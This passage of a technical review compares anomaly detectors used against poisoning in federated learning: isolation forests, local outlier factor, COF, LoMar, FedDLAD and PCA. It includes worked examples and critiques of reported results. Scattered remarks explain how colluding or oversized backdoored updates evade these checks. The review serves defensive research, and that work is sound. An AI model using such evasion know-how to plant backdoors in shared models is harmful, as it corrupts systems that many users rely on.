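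Colluding clients that send similar updates produce clusters of anomalies. Another option for detecting them is to change how the forest chooses its cuts. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) found that some non-uniform ways of choosing features or cut points make clustered outliers easier to identify. A different detector may also work better. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), the isolation forest was the best detector overall, but a method that compares angles between points was clearly the best on benchmarks with highly clustered anomalies.

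### Why raw weights do not suit it

An isolation forest also uses only a small part of a long weight vector. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* that a fully grown tree separating $n$ distinct points makes $n - 1$ cuts, one at each internal node. With 100 clients, a tree makes at most 99 cuts, and 100 trees make at most 9,900. Each cut uses a single weight, so the forest uses less than 1% of the weights in a model with a million, and at most 0.6% of those in the digit-recognition network.

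This matters most when an attacker changes only a small share of the weights. If the attacker changes only the digit network's last layer, which has 0.3% of the weights, about 30 of the 9,900 cuts will fall in that layer. Cuts near the top of a tree shorten paths the most, and there is only a 27% chance that any of the 100 trees makes its first cut there. Nearly all the other cuts split the updates by differences unrelated to the attack.

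The forest does better against an attacker who multiplies a whole update by ten. Almost every weight in such an update has an extreme value, so a cut on almost any weight will separate it from the other updates. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* suggests that irrelevant features hurt isolation forests less than competing detectors. But a forest can tolerate irrelevant features only if it cuts on the relevant ones often enough.

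With a short list of statistics, the trees can easily cover every feature. If 100 trees make 9,900 cuts over 11 features, each feature gets about 900 of them. Detection then depends on whether the attack shows up in those 11 statistics.

### Slanted cuts

A standard forest is also biased because each cut uses one feature and so runs parallel to an axis. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018) showed this in *Extended Isolation Forest* by mapping the scores for a round cloud of points. The scores should depend only on distance from the centre, but the maps showed bands of low scores running out from the cloud along both axes. A point in one of these bands looks more normal than an equally distant point on the diagonal.

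Two clouds, centred on (0, 10) and (10, 0), produced a worse error. Their bands crossed near (0, 0) and (10, 10), and the forest gave low anomaly scores to these empty areas, which Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters. In federated learning, the two clouds could be two groups of honest clients with different data. An attacker's update near (10, 10) would then look fairly normal because it shares one coordinate with each group, even though no honest client sends anything similar.

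To fix this, Hariri and colleagues proposed the extended isolation forest, which replaces each axis-parallel cut with one at a random angle. The server draws a random direction $\vec n$ and a random point $\vec p$ within the range of the data, and sends an update $\vec x$ to one side if $(\vec x - \vec p)\cdot \vec n \le 0$ and to the other if not. In the two-cloud test, they trained both kinds of forest on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. The probability that a random anomaly scored higher than a random normal point was 0.869 with the standard forest and 0.999 with the extended one. The gains on real data were smaller, from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite measurements and from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data.

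Slanted cuts combine features, so their units matter again, and a feature with a large range can dominate the others. The server can rescale the features first. It can also tilt the cuts to make the forest more sensitive to some features than to others, as *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) proposes.

A slanted cut through raw updates covers every weight, but it mixes the poisoned weights with all the others. In the earlier attack, the changes to the digit network's last layer are three times as large as an honest client's, yet along a random direction the poisoned update's typical value is only 1.2% larger than an honest update's. Storing a full direction for each of 9,900 cuts would also take about 16 billion numbers. The extended forest is therefore an improvement for short lists of features, but it does not make raw weights a good input.

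### Forests in federated learning

The federated defences that use isolation forests on updates do work with short lists. *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the central server with a blockchain, a shared record that the clients maintain together. Each client trains its own isolation forest, called a judge model, and the clients vote on which one to use.

To train a judge, a client repeatedly trains the initial model on a public data set. For each batch, it calculates nine statistics of the gradients (the directions in which training would move the weights), including the mean, the skew and the largest value. It then summarises each statistic over all batches by its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range, which gives 45 numbers per training run. To check a submitted model, the clients run it on held-out public data, calculate the same 45 numbers without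 changing the model, and feed them to the judge. A model enters the average only if more than half of the clients vote for it.

FIDELIS therefore scores how a client's model responds to known data, rather than examining the weights alone. It needs clean public data for the same task, but no examples of poisoning.

Carney and colleagues tested it on telling cats from dogs, with 50, 100 and 150 clients. A quarter of the clients were malicious and poisoned 35% of their data by relabelling dogs as cats. From the sixth epoch (pass through the data) onwards, the judge caught about 95% to 100% of the poisoned models, though the set-up they describe has only five epochs. The F1 score was mostly between 70% and 75%. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged models that are poisoned.

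With 100 clients, a detection rate of 97.5% and an F1 score of 72.5% imply that the judge flags about 42 models, 18 of them honest, which is a false alarm rate of about 24%. The shared model still stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% malicious clients, but the test was easy. Every client had 400 images of each animal, many of them also held by other clients, and training started from a network that already recognised images. Excluding a quarter of the honest clients would do little harm under those conditions. Carney and colleagues also do not report accuracy under the same attack without the filter.

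*SecureFed-AI* (Khudier, Abbas and Abdulhadi, 2026) applies the forest more directly to the updates. It reduces each update to 11 statistics, such as its mean, its length and the share of near-zero entries, and scores it with 100 trees. In the experiment, four clients, one of them malicious, trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The share of positive reviews in each client's data ranged from 20% to 80%.

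The detection rate was 96.4% and the false alarm rate 4.4%. Random noise was the easiest attack to catch, at 98.7%, and backdoors were the hardest, at 94.2%. With only five statistics instead of 11, the overall detection rate fell to 89.7%. The detection rate was still 94.0% when rounds grew to 64 clients.

These are good numbers, but the main experiment is very small. The forest learns what is normal from "valid" updates in the first three rounds, when four clients can send at most 12 updates. The server cannot independently check which of these are valid, so an attacker who starts early could influence the baseline. An attacker who behaves honestly for those three rounds would leave the baseline clean, but their later updates would still have to pass the forest's check.

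The server may flag no more than 40% of clients in a round, which also complicates the results. With four clients, it can flag only one, which is also the number of attackers. If the attacker attacks in every round and the server catches it 96.4% of the time, the server can flag an honest client in at most 3.6% of rounds. With three honest clients, the false alarm rate is then at most 1.2%. The reported 4.4% must therefore include rounds without an attack, or the limit did not work as described. Khudier and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

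*FLIFRA*, a third system with an isolation forest, applies the forest to training data, so it is not evidence about how forests perform on weights. Anley, Genovese and colleagues write that the forest identifies anomalies in model updates, but in their algorithm each client runs it on its own training examples, removes those with high scores, and trains on the rest. The server, which uses no forest, compares each update with the median update and gives less weight to clients that have often been far from it.

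The system performed well at recognising network attacks. With 40% poisoning on one data set, its F1 score was 94.9%, compared with 92.3% for the server's part alone and 85.7% for plain federated averaging. The difference between the first two figures comes from cleaning local data, so it doesn't show whether a forest can recognise poisoned weights. The cleaning step also works only if the client runs it, and Anley and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the compromised devices and so could skip it.

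## Local outlier factor: a client should be judged against its neighbours

The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares each update with its nearest neighbours instead of with the whole round. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) argue in *LOF* that this is necessary because normal density varies from place to place. In their example, 400 points form a loose cluster, 100 form a dense one, and one stray point lies just outside the dense cluster. The stray is closer to the dense cluster than the loose points are to one another, so any fixed distance threshold that marks it as an outlier also marks the whole loose cluster.

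The same thing can happen in federated learning when honest clients form several groups. Suppose 20 clients with nearly identical data send updates about 0.1 apart, and another 20 with more varied data send updates about 2 apart. A poisoned update lies 1 away from the first group. Judged only by distance to its neighbours, it looks more normal than half the honest updates. But it is about ten times as far from its neighbours as they are from each other, while for every honest update these two distances are about the same.

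The method also doesn't need honest updates to cluster around a single centre. A group of honest clients can be far from everyone else and still look normal, as long as each member has enough close neighbours. A lone update between two groups gets a high score, though an isolation forest has trouble catching it.

### From distances to a score

The server first picks a number of neighbours, $k$. The rest of the calculation takes four steps.

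1. The *k-distance* of an update $o$, written $d_k(o)$, is the distance from $o$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The neighbourhood $N_k(o)$ contains every other update within that distance, so it can have more than $k$ members if there are ties.
2. The *reachability distance* from $x$ to $o$ is the ordinary distance, but never less than the k-distance of $o$:

$$\text{reach}_k(x, o) = \max\{d_k(o),\, d(x, o)\} .$$

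3. The *local reachability density* of $x$ is the inverse of its mean reachability distance to its neighbours:

$$\text{lrd}_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \text{reach}_k(x, o)\right)^{-1} .$$

4. The *local outlier factor* is the mean density of the neighbours divided by the density of $x$ itself:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)} .$$

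A score near 1 means that an update's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. A score of 4 means that the neighbours' surroundings are four times as dense as the update's own. The second step keeps the scores stable. Without it, two updates that happened to be very close together would get very high densities, and their neighbours would look abnormal by comparison.

### The eight updates again

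With $k = 1$, the nearest neighbour of the poisoned update P is another poisoned update, Q, at a distance of 0.2. Both have a density of 1/0.2 = 5, so both score 1, which counts as normal. The honest update G is 4.12 from its nearest neighbour, E, so its density is 1/4.12. E has a density of 1, so G scores 4.12.

With $k = 3$, P's neighbours are Q, E and D. Q is still only 0.2 away, but Q's own third-nearest neighbour is 3.77 away, so the reachability distance from P to Q is 3.77. The reachability distances to E and D are 3.16 and 3.61. The mean of all three is 3.51, so P's density is 1/3.51 = 0.285. The densities of Q, E and D are 0.280, 0.680 and 0.621, with a mean of 0.527, so P scores 0.527/0.285 = 1.85.

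The scores for all the useful values of $k$, and one that is too large, are:

| k | P (poisoned) | Q (poisoned) | G (honest, rare data) | Highest of A to E (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3.35 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.59 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 2.21 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

From $k = 2$ to $k = 4$, the poisoned pair stands out clearly from the main group, but G has the highest score. A server that drops only the highest-scoring update therefore removes G, and it has to drop three to remove both P and Q. The method fails at $k = 5$ because each of A to E has only four neighbours within the group, so its fifth is P. Their local densities then fall sharply, and P and Q look more normal than the honest updates D and E.

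LOF works well in the easier variant, where G is at (2, 0). At $k = 3$, all six honest updates score exactly 1.00, while P scores 2.16 and Q scores 2.21. Any $k$ from 2 to 5 gives the poisoned pair the two highest scores. At $k = 1$, however, all eight updates score 1.00, so a poor choice of $k$ can hide the attack even in this variant.

### How many neighbours

A short calculation shows where the limits on $k$ come from. Suppose $m$ colluding clients send nearly identical updates, at a distance $R$ from a large honest group whose members have typical reachability distances of $r$. If $k$ is less than $m$, each colluding client finds all its neighbours among its accomplices, and its score is about 1. Once $k$ reaches $m$, the neighbourhood includes $m - 1$ accomplices and $k - m + 1$ honest clients. All the reachability distances from the colluding clients are now about $R$, so their density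 is $1/R$, and the honest neighbours' density is $1/r$. The score is therefore roughly

$$\frac{(m-1) + (k-m+1)\,R/r}{k} .$$

If $R$ is four times $r$ and ten clients collude, each of them scores 1 at $k = 9$, 1.3 at $k = 10$ and 2.65 at $k = 20$. So $k$ has to be at least the number of colluding clients, and preferably well above it, or accomplices still make up most of each colluder's neighbourhood.

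The same formula applies to an honest group that lies apart from the rest. If it has $s$ members, each has $s - 1$ companions, and a larger $k$ makes the whole group look abnormal. To catch the colluding clients and spare every honest group, the server needs

$$m \le k \le s - 1 ,$$

where $s$ is the size of the smallest honest group. Breunig and colleagues show both effects on a data set with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The ten points are strong outliers for $k$ between 10 and 35. From $k = 45$ the cluster of 35 becomes outlying as well. If the ten were colluding clients and the 35 were honest clients with unusual data, a $k$ of 20 would separate them and a $k$ of 50 would flag both.

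When the smallest honest group is no larger than the group of colluding clients, no $k$ catches the colluding clients without also removing honest ones. For example, suppose a round of 50 updates has ten colluding clients and honest groups of 25, ten and five, and the three smaller groups are each a distance of $4r$ from the largest. At $k = 12$, the colluding clients and the ten honest clients both score 1.75, while the group of five scores 3.0 because more of its neighbours are outsiders. A threshold low enough to catch the colluding clients therefore also removes the 15 honest clients in the two smaller honest groups. G is the extreme case, an honest group of one, so it has the highest score in every row of the table.

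The value of $m$ is also unknown and varies from round to round. If ten of 50 clients collude and the server samples half the clients each round, five colluding clients take part on average. But $k = 5$ would be too small in the 36% of rounds that include six or more of them. Setting $k = 8$ would reduce this to about 0.5% of rounds, but every honest group in a round of 25 would then need at least nine members.

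The original LOF paper recommends computing scores for a range of $k$, starting at 10 or more, and keeping each point's highest score. This suits data sets with hundreds of points, where a $k$ below 10 produces random fluctuations. In a round of 25 updates, setting $k$ to 20 already assumes that nearly all clients are honest and alike. Keeping the highest score also means that a falsely high score at any one $k$ in the range can get an honest client flagged.

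When $k$ is small, colluding clients can even make honest clients look anomalous. With $k = 1$, an honest client whose nearest neighbour is P, at a distance of 1, would score 5, because P and Q are so close together that the density around them is extremely high. Similarity among poisoned updates seems to be common in practice. *STAR-FL* (2026) reports that poisoned last-layer updates resemble one another more than honest ones do, and *FedTrident* (2026) discards the denser of two clusters, the reverse of what LOF would do.

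Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, set $k$ to half the number of clients. They assume that honest clients are the majority and form one dense neighbourhood, with malicious clients scattered around it. Under those assumptions, any $k$ from the number of malicious clients up to half of all clients should work. But setting $k$ to half leaves no room for several honest groups, since at most one group can contain more than half the clients.

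They also found that one pass with a fixed threshold misses attackers, partly because attackers mask one another. They therefore remove the clients above the threshold, recompute all the scores with a smaller $k$, and repeat until no client exceeds it. When the data is heterogeneous, honest clients are further apart, their densities fall, and the attackers' scores can stay below the threshold even after several passes. So after a first pass with a high threshold, the server looks for remaining clients that are further than average from the others, then lowers the threshold to the mean LOF of those clients.

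This procedure achieved an average F1 score of 97.6% over 30 attack set-ups on images and text. However, Zhang and colleagues compare client models' responses to clean test data held by the server, not their weights. Their result is evidence that LOF can work well when the distances are informative, but we can infer little from it about whether distances between raw updates are informative enough.

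### Following chains of neighbours

LOF assumes that normal points lie in dense places, which isn't always true. Honest updates might lie along a thin line, for example if clients differ mainly in how long they trained and so move different distances in the same direction. A point on a line has few others around it, and a poisoned update slightly off the line may have a similar density. The connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) addresses this case. Tang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing Effectiveness of Outlier Detections for Low Density Patterns* (2002) and analysed it further in *Capabilities of outlier detection schemes in large datasets, framework and methodologies* (2005).

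COF starts at an update and builds a chain through its $k$ nearest neighbours. At each step it adds whichever remaining neighbour is closest to any update already in the chain. If there are no ties, this gives $k$ links with lengths $e_1, \dots, e_k$, and the average chaining distance is

$$a_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2(k+1-i)}{k(k+1)}\, e_i .$$

The weights add up to 1 and shrink along the chain, so the first links count most. COF is $a_k(x)$ divided by the mean of $a_k$ over the neighbours of $x$.

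On a line of points spaced 1 apart, every link has length 1, however few points the surrounding plane contains. Tang and colleagues put one point 3 away from such a line and another 5 beyond that. With $k = 10$, those two points score 1.35 and 2.1, and a point on the line scores 0.96. In a second test, with 91 normal points on two lines and nine outliers, LOF could not separate the outliers from the normal points at any $k$. COF separated them narrowly at $k = 13$, where the lowest outlier scored 1.08 and the highest normal point scored 1.00.

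COF has the opposite weakness. In one test, 20 outliers formed an evenly spaced line leading out of a disc of 180 normal points with the same spacing. COF could not tell the outliers from the normal points, even when the researchers combined its results for different values of $k$. LOF could, because the line is less dense than the disc.

The weighting is a serious drawback when clients collude. At $k = 3$, P's chain starts with a link of 0.2 to Q, which gets half the total weight. The long link of 3.16 to E gets only a third, and the last link, from E to D, has length 1. The weighted average is 1.32, which gives P a score of 1.19, compared with 1.85 under LOF. G scores 2.76. In the easier variant, P and Q still have the highest scores, but they score only 1.19 against 1.00 for the honest updates, while LOF scored P and Q above 2.

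The problem grows with the number of accomplices. If ten malicious clients send nearly identical updates and $k$ is 15, the first nine links have lengths close to zero. The jump to the honest clients is the tenth link, which has a weight of 5%, compared with 12.5% for a lone attacker, where the jump is the first link.

### LoMar: a smoother density, one label at a time

*LoMar* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2021) was an early adaptation of these ideas to federated learning. It finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each update, with $k$ up to 40% of the clients, the largest share of attackers it is meant to withstand. It uses kernel density estimation instead of reachability distances. Each neighbour contributes some density, which falls smoothly with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth parameter, and the density at a point is the average of these contributions.

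LoMar also treats each output label separately. For the weights that belong to label $r$, it divides the neighbours' mean density by the update's own density, much as LOF does, and then multiplies the ratios for all labels. Multiplying makes an attack on one label easier to see. If an update has a ratio of 5 for one digit and 1 for the other nine, the product is 5, while the average would be only 1.4. But small deviations also multiply, so an honest client with a ratio of 1.2 for all ten digits scores $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, which is higher than the attacker's score.

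LoMar's threshold is the smaller of 1 and a value derived from a bound on the false alarm rate. The published formula and algorithm are inconsistent, because the formula gives high scores to isolated updates, but the algorithm keeps updates that score at or above the threshold and drops the rest. Implemented as written, LoMar would drop updates in unusually dense regions, which might catch colluding clients but does not match the paper's explanation.

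In one reported test on MNIST, 100 malicious clients joined 1,000 honest ones and relabelled 7s as 1s. Accuracy on the targeted digit was 97.7% with LoMar, 7.8% without a defence and 98.2% without an attack. But the model was very simple, with a single layer and fewer than 8,000 weights, and the honest clients' data were all random samples from the same set. On face images with a larger network, the gain was smaller, from 78.9% to 83.9%. When Li and colleagues gave each client a larger share of one class, accuracy fell for every defence they tested, though least for LoMar. They attribute the decline to false alarms on honest clients.

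### FedDLAD: a neighbour test with two repairs

FedDLAD tries to correct the mistakes of a neighbour-based score in both directions. Each round has three stages.

In the first, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models, scores the clients with COF, and splits them into a trusted and an untrusted group. Ding and colleagues use the models' full weights here, not the updates. The weights all clients share make these distances tiny, but COF is a ratio, so the scale cancels out. For small updates, the cosine distance between two models is approximately

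$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2}{2\lVert w_t \rVert^2} ,$$

counting only the parts of the updates at right angles to $w_t$. So in effect the first stage compares squared distances between updates, and an attacker who multiplies their update changes their score. The paper does not give the value of $k$ or the rule for splitting the scores.

The second stage looks for poison that the first one missed. For each weight, the server finds the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of the clients' updates and accepts values between

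$$Q_1 - \mu(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad\text{and}\quad Q_3 + \mu(Q_3 - Q_1) ,$$

where $\mu$ sets the strictness. It reverses the sign of any value outside this range. Setting such values to zero or replacing them with the median worked much worse: even on CIFAR-10, where these alternatives did best, attack success stayed above 40%. Reversing signs brought it down to 2.4% on average over four data sets. A plausible reason is that the reversed values cancel some of the poison that stays within the accepted range.

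However, reversing a value does not reduce its magnitude. In the earlier example with ten clients, it would turn the attacker's −1.00 into +1.00 and the mean update from −0.082 into 0.118, whereas the honest value is 0.02. An attacker who knows the rule could also send the opposite of what they want and let the server reverse it, if their update gets past the first stage.

In the third stage, the server readmits some untrusted clients. It averages the corrected updates of the trusted group into a reference and measures the cosine similarity between this reference and each untrusted update. It then returns up to $n$ of the most similar updates to the average, as long as their similarity is above zero. This test is lenient, because a backdoored update that was also trained on the normal task may well point in roughly the same direction as the reference.

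In the experiments, the server sampled half of the 50 clients in each round. The ten malicious clients put a small trigger pattern on images of class 0 and relabelled them as class 5. At an alpha of 0.5, FedDLAD held attack success between 0.3% and 4.4% on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, compared with 81% to 100% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points. On SVHN, the only other defence that worked was FLTrust, with 6.2% attack success, and it needs a trusted data set. Attack success was above 61% with each of the other seven defences.

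When clients had similar data, FedDLAD also handled three kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. Attack success was 3.3% with a complete trigger, 0.2% with a trigger divided among clients, and 0.2% when the attacker replaced the global model while limiting the size of the malicious update. FLAME did about as well, at 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.4%, with slightly lower accuracy. Even when half the clients were malicious, FedDLAD kept attack success at 8.6% on CIFAR-10. With that many attackers in a round of 25 clients, hardly any $k$ can satisfy the limits derived above, so probably either the attackers' updates were too scattered to form a tight group or the second stage provided most of the protection.

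Ding and colleagues also measured what each stage contributes. With similar data, COF alone cut attack success to 0.5% or less on all three data sets they tested, and the other stages made little difference. With heterogeneous data, the attack success rates were very different:

| Data set | COF alone | With sign reversal | With readmission as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 96.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
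| SVHN | 85.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |

On FashionMNIST and SVHN, COF alone left the attack about as successful as it was with no defence. This is a poor result for a method meant to cope with differences between clients, especially since the main experiments with heterogeneous data used alphas of 0.5 and 1, which make clients differ much less than the 0.1 common elsewhere. Readmitting clients raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points, but on FashionMNIST it also partly restored the backdoor. Nearly all the protection came from checking each weight separately. Ding and colleagues did not test that check without COF, so FedDLAD might work just as well on heterogeneous data without comparing clients with their neighbours.

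## Principal component analysis: honest updates share a few directions

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Using PCA as a detector assumes that clients training the same model move its weights in similar ways. If honest updates differ mainly along a few common directions, a poisoned update will have a large residual, the part of it that lies outside those directions. PCA can also expose colluding clients, which isolation forests and LOF struggle to detect because the clients' updates are similar. When several clients push the model the same way, their shared push can become a leading direction, and the server can look for clients far out along it.

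### Two scores from one calculation

The server first subtracts the round's mean update $\mu$ from every update and stacks the results as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$. It then computes the inner product of every pair of rows, which gives the $n \times n$ matrix $XX^\top$. It calculates the principal directions $v_j = X^\top u_j/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ from the eigenvectors $u_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of this matrix. The server therefore doesn't need to build the $d \times d$ covariance matrix, which would have 2.8 trillion entries for the digit-recognition network.

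The server keeps the first $r$ directions and can then compute either of two scores:

$$T(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \big(v_j \cdot (x-\mu)\big)^2, \qquad R(x) = \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 - T(x) .$$

$T$ measures how far an update lies along the leading components, and $R$ measures the residual. Both depend on how many components are kept. In a round of 50 updates, for example, keeping all 49 possible components would make every residual zero.

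In the eight-client example, the first component carries 63% of the variance in the hard version, where the honest update G is at (6, 0). In the easier variant, with G at (2, 0), it carries 89%. With $r = 1$, the square roots of the two scores are:

| Update | Hard: residual | Hard: along first component | Easier: residual | Easier: along first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (poisoned) | 1.83 | 2.10 | 0.08 | 3.00 |
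| Q (poisoned) | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.19 | 3.17 |
| G (honest) | 3.11 | 2.88 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| Highest of A to E (honest) | 0.77 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 1.98 |

In the hard version, G scores highest on both measures. In the easier version, the score along the first component catches P and Q by a clear margin, but the residual score ranks them as the two most normal updates in the round. This happens because P and Q cause most of the variance, so the first component points towards them and leaves them with almost no residual.

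The two scores disagree because they rest on opposite assumptions. The residual score works if honest variation is concentrated in a few directions and the poison lies outside them. The score along the leading components works if honest variation is spread over many directions and the poison is concentrated in one. A server could flag updates that are high on either score, but this would also flag more honest clients.

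Even a lone attacker can evade the residual score by sending a huge update. The first principal component then turns towards that update, and the update's residual shrinks to almost nothing. The server could instead learn the directions from earlier rounds, provided those rounds contained no poisoned updates.

### Do honest updates really share directions?

There is good evidence that gradients share a few directions over the course of training. Gur-Ari (2018) reports in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that the gradient soon lies mostly within a small, slowly changing set of directions, where the model's error curves most sharply. In *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022) applied PCA to the gradients from successive epochs. The number of components needed to explain 95% to 99% of the variance was often as low as a tenth of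 the number of epochs.

But these results come from one model over many epochs, not many clients in one round. PCA also subtracts the round's mean, which removes whatever all the clients have in common. The remaining differences could point in many directions, so these results only weakly support the residual score.

### How small a shared push can be

PCA's main strength is that it combines evidence from several clients. Suppose 100 clients train a model with a million weights, and honest updates differ only by independent noise with variance 1 in each weight. An honest update is then about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ from the mean. Ten colluding clients add the same vector, of length $s$, to otherwise ordinary updates.

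A proof in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), shows that if the mean of a share $\varepsilon$ of the points is shifted by $s$, the variance in the direction of the shift rises by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2$, which is $0.09s^2$ here.

The server has only 100 updates, so noise alone will make some directions look important. Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model, in which one direction has variance $\lambda$ and all the others have variance 1. As *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) explains, the first component starts to pick up the special direction when

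$$\lambda > 1 + \sqrt{d/n} .$$

Here $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 100, so the push becomes visible when $0.09s^2 > 100$, which means $s$ must exceed about 33, only 3% of the length of an honest update.

A test that scores each update separately would miss a push this small. The push raises the squared distance of each colluding client's update from the mean by about 1,111, which is only 0.8 standard deviations, because the squared distances of honest updates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d} = 1{,}414$.

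PCA does better because it uses the inner products between different clients' updates. For two honest clients, the inner product averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000. For two colluding clients it averages 1,111, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a single pair. But ten colluding clients form 45 pairs, whose inner products add up to about 50,000, with a standard deviation of about 6,700.

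Detection improves quickly above the threshold. At $s = 50$, the same model predicts that colluding and honest clients will be more than six standard deviations apart along the first component. Each colluding client would still score only 1.8 standard deviations above normal on a test of individual distances.

These formulas describe very large tables, and the threshold is less sharp in practice. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that with fixed numbers of points and dimensions, the probability of losing the true direction increases gradually.

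The server can also identify colluding clients before the first component reliably shows which weights they attacked. At $s = 50$, it can already drop the suspicious clients, even though the cosine similarity between that component and the true push is only about 0.13.

For a lone attacker, the threshold rises to about 100. A push that long already puts the update seven standard deviations further from the mean than normal, so the simple distance test would catch it too, and PCA has an advantage only when attackers collude.

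Colluding clients could respond by sending smaller pushes over more rounds. The server could then pool updates from several rounds. With ten rounds of 100 updates, the threshold falls to about 19, assuming the push keeps its direction and the honest noise is independent between rounds.

### When honest variation is not just noise

The calculation depends heavily on honest updates differing only by uniform noise. *MANDERA* (2021), which detects malicious clients by ranking their values for each weight, also treats honest updates as independent Gaussian noise. Its argument relies on clients having IID data.

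Mishra (2025) goes further in *Spectral Sentinel*, claiming that even very heterogeneous honest updates have the pattern of variances expected from random noise. The proof sketch requires only that each weight's variance is bounded, which is not enough to guarantee this pattern. For example, if half the honest clients add 1 to every weight and the other half subtract 1, each weight has a variance of 1, but all the variation lies in a single direction.

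Groups of honest clients can create a leading component in the same way as colluding clients. If ten honest clients have mostly truck images, and their updates share a push of 50 as a result, PCA will separate them from the rest as clearly as it would separate ten attackers. A split between two equal halves of the honest clients has an even larger effect, because it adds $0.25h^2$ to the variance, where $h$ is the distance between the halves. At $h = 20$, it adds as much as the attackers' push of 33.

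Differences in how long clients train can also hide an attack. If the mean update has length 1,000 and clients' progress along it varies by 10%, the variance in that direction is 10,000, a hundred times the variance the attackers add at the threshold. Scaling every update to the same length removes most of this effect, but not the differences caused by unusual data. The server could also check the second and third components, but PCA doesn't identify which component is malicious.

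### Filtering along the first component

Tran and colleagues used the idea to filter out poisoned training examples. They train a network on all the data. For each label, they take the network's internal representation of every example with that label, subtract the mean, and find the first principal direction. Each example's score is its squared coordinate along that direction. If they expect at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples to be poisoned, they remove the share $1.5\varepsilon$ with the highest scores and retrain the network.

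They tested this on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 backdoored images to the 5,000 images of one label. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained on clean data was 1.2%. The filter also worked when they combined cats and dogs into a single "pets" label, which made the clean examples more varied.

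This is strong evidence that the method works on training examples, but a server scoring updates has a harder task. The filter did not work on raw images because the backdoor signal was too weak. It worked on the network's internal representations because training amplifies features that help predict the label. Poison may not stand out as clearly in raw updates.

The server also has far fewer updates than the filter needs. With unlimited data, the filter separates the two groups if $s^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction. With unit noise and 10% poisoning, a push of about 7.7 is enough. But the version for finite samples needs on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$ updates, which is more than ten million for a model with a million weights.

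Removing $1.5\varepsilon$ also excludes honest clients. A server that expects ten colluding clients out of 100 would drop 15 every round, at least five of them honest.

### Label flipping in 2020

Tolpegin and colleagues made the problem easier by using far fewer weights and more updates. For each class that an attacker might target, their method keeps only the weights connected to that class's output, collects them from many rounds, standardises them, and plots the first two principal components.

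They trained models on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST for 200 rounds, with five of the 50 clients taking part in each round. Between 2% and 20% of the clients flipped labels. The plots used updates from about 190 rounds, or roughly 950 updates. At 2% there was one malicious client, who would have contributed about 19 of those updates. In every plot, the poisoned updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even though the model had changed a lot during those rounds.

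The results show that label flipping can clearly affect a small, well-chosen set of weights. However, the algorithm produces a plot rather than a decision rule, so there is no detection rate or false alarm rate. The server also needs many rounds of history to make this plot. Tolpegin and colleagues argue that this delay is acceptable because the model can recover from early poisoning once the attackers are gone.

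All clients had IID data, which made the test much easier. An honest client without dog pictures has no examples labelled "dog", just like a client that relabels all its dogs as cats. Both train the model to predict "dog" less often, so their updates to that output may look similar. Tolpegin and colleagues left heterogeneous data to future work.

*STAR-FL* also reduces last-layer updates to two principal components, but it then clusters them and checks each cluster further.

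### Robust PCA

A few extreme updates can distort ordinary PCA because it squares distances. Robust PCA tries to prevent this by splitting the table into $X = L + S$, where $L$ has only a few directions and $S$ has only a few non-zero entries. Ideally, $L$ contains the honest pattern and $S$ contains the poison. The usual version minimises

$$\lVert L\rVert_* + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert S\rVert_1$$

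when there are more weights than clients. The first term is the sum of the singular values of $L$, and the second contains the sum of the absolute values in $S$.

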